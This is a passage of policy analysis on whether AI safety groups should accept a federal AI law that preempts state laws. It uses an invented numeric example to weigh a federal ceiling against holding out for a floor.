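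Knapp, who had warned that the preemption fight could block such a law, would judge a bill by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI, even if it leaves some questions about state power unsettled.

However, part of the federal advantage has yet to be realized. Khan found that CAISI still lacked the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements it would need to use the government's classified intelligence. Giving up a working state law for a potential advantage is risky, though the delayed override would reduce the risk.

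Whether to hold out depends on how likely a better offer is. In an invented example, safety groups value the present state laws at 20, a strong federal law with a ceiling at 60, and the same law with a floor at 80. If they turn down the ceiling, they might get the floor later, or they might be left with only the state laws. Refusing makes sense only if they think the chance of getting the floor is better than two in three. Democratic control of Congress has raised that chance, but the filibuster and Trump's veto probably still keep it below two in three. On these numbers, the groups should take a strong ceiling if offered one.

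If California enacted its stricter bills, the state laws might be worth 40 instead of 20. It would then make sense for safety groups to refuse the ceiling if they had a better than even chance of getting the floor. Stricter state laws would make companies willing to concede more, but would also give safety groups more reason to wait.
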